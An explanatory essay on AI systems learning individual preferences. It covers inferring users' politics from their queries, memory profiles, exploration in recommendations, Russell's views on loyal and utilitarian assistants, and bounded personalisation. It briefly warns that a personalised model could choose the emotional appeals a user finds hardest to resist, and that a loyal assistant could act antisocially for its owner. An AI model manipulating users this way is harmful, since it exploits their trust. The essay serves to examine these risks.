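Jain and colleagues had models describe each student's politics from two weeks of the student's real queries, most of which were about other subjects. The descriptions were at least somewhat accurate for 71 per cent of participants with GPT 4.1 Mini and 45 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues for personal models but warns that a system with such knowledge of a user could choose the arguments and emotional appeals that the user would find hardest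 to resist.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all keep details about users between conversations. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, extracted system prompts suggest that these assistants usually insert the details as plain text at the start of each new conversation. Plain text makes correction possible, because a user who can see the entry "is vegetarian" can tell whether it is right, whereas she couldn't interpret the latent codes in variational preference learning. But correcting or deleting an entry doesn't prevent a model from inferring things about her from the others. Jain and colleagues also note that companies reveal little about how they build and use these profiles. Developers could show users the important inferences along with the stored facts, and keep health or political details out of conversations about other subjects.

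### Only more of the same

A system that always offers what a person has liked before will never learn what else she would like. Suppose a diner's usual dish at a canteen is worth 6 to her, and the canteen's assistant gives a new dish a 30 per cent chance of being worth 9 and a 70 per cent chance of being worth 3 (invented values). For a single meal the usual dish is better, since the new one has an expected value of 4.8. Over ten meals, the usual dish gives a total of 60, while trying the new dish once and then serving whichever she prefers gives an expected total of 4.8 + 9 × (0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 6), or 66.9. A system that plans one meal at a time will therefore keep serving the usual dish, and its predictions will look accurate because it never tests its other guesses.

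The same thing can happen with information. Jain and colleagues cite a study in which people searched more selectively when they used language models to learn about political issues. The remedy is to reserve some suggestions for areas where the model's predictions are uncertain, and to tell the user why those suggestions are there. An assistant should try this with lunch before medical treatment, because a bad lunch does little harm.

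### Preferences that harm other people

Even if an assistant has an accurate model of one person, acting on that person's preferences may hurt somebody else. According to the 80,000 Hours introduction, Russell rejects assistants that are loyal only to their owners because they would give an advantage to people who care less about others. Laws wouldn't fully prevent this, because a very capable machine would find legal ways to behave antisocially, such as jumping queues. But an assistant that cared equally about everyone might leave its owner to help people in Somalia, who need more help, so few customers would buy one.

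In *Russell's Human Compatible*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objects to ruling out loyal assistants. People already hire lawyers who serve a single client, and society tolerates this because other rules restrict what lawyers may do. Russell worries that such rules won't hold against a much cleverer agent.

Russell's own starting point is to add up everyone's utilities. He told Gardels that a machine which did this would automatically reflect different values. An action that affected only Chinese people would follow their preferences, and likewise for Americans. When the two groups' preferences conflicted, someone would have to make a trade-off, whether a machine or the United Nations. Russell added that a person's right to life outweighs anyone else's religious belief that requires killing them.

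The sum by itself doesn't guarantee that limit. Suppose a video humiliates one person, who loses 500, and amuses 1,000 viewers, who each gain 1 (the numbers are invented). The total is +500, so the machine publishes the video. It wouldn't if it ignored pleasure in other people's suffering, and Russell considers giving less weight to motives such as envy. But then somebody has to decide which motives count, which brings back the question of whose values the machine should have.

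The sum also requires a common scale, which people's choices don't provide. Russell's slides mention the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", whose gains are so large that a machine maximising the total would give it everything. They also cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If people share the same beliefs about the future, any policy that can't be improved for one person without harming another maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be.

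A majority may also want something wrong, such as factory farming. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of Russell's book, reports his answer that following the majority is better than having one programmer impose ideals on everyone, and that the machine's behaviour will improve as people's views do. But if the machine also shapes those views, as in the feedback loop that *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes, it could delay that improvement.

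Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed in 2024 that systems should adapt to individual users only within set limits. A builder can do this by removing the forbidden options first and then using the personal model to choose among the rest, so that the user's preferences never change what is permitted. For example, the assistant could refuse to help any user track a former partner's movements.

Fixed limits suit serious harms that people can describe in advance, but they work badly for problems like queue-jumping and noisy parties, where small harms to others add up and no rule covers every case. In such cases, the assistant can give other people's interests some weight when it compares the permitted options, as a considerate person would. Society still has to agree on the limits and the weights, and Freedman's open vote is one way to let people see and challenge the choice.
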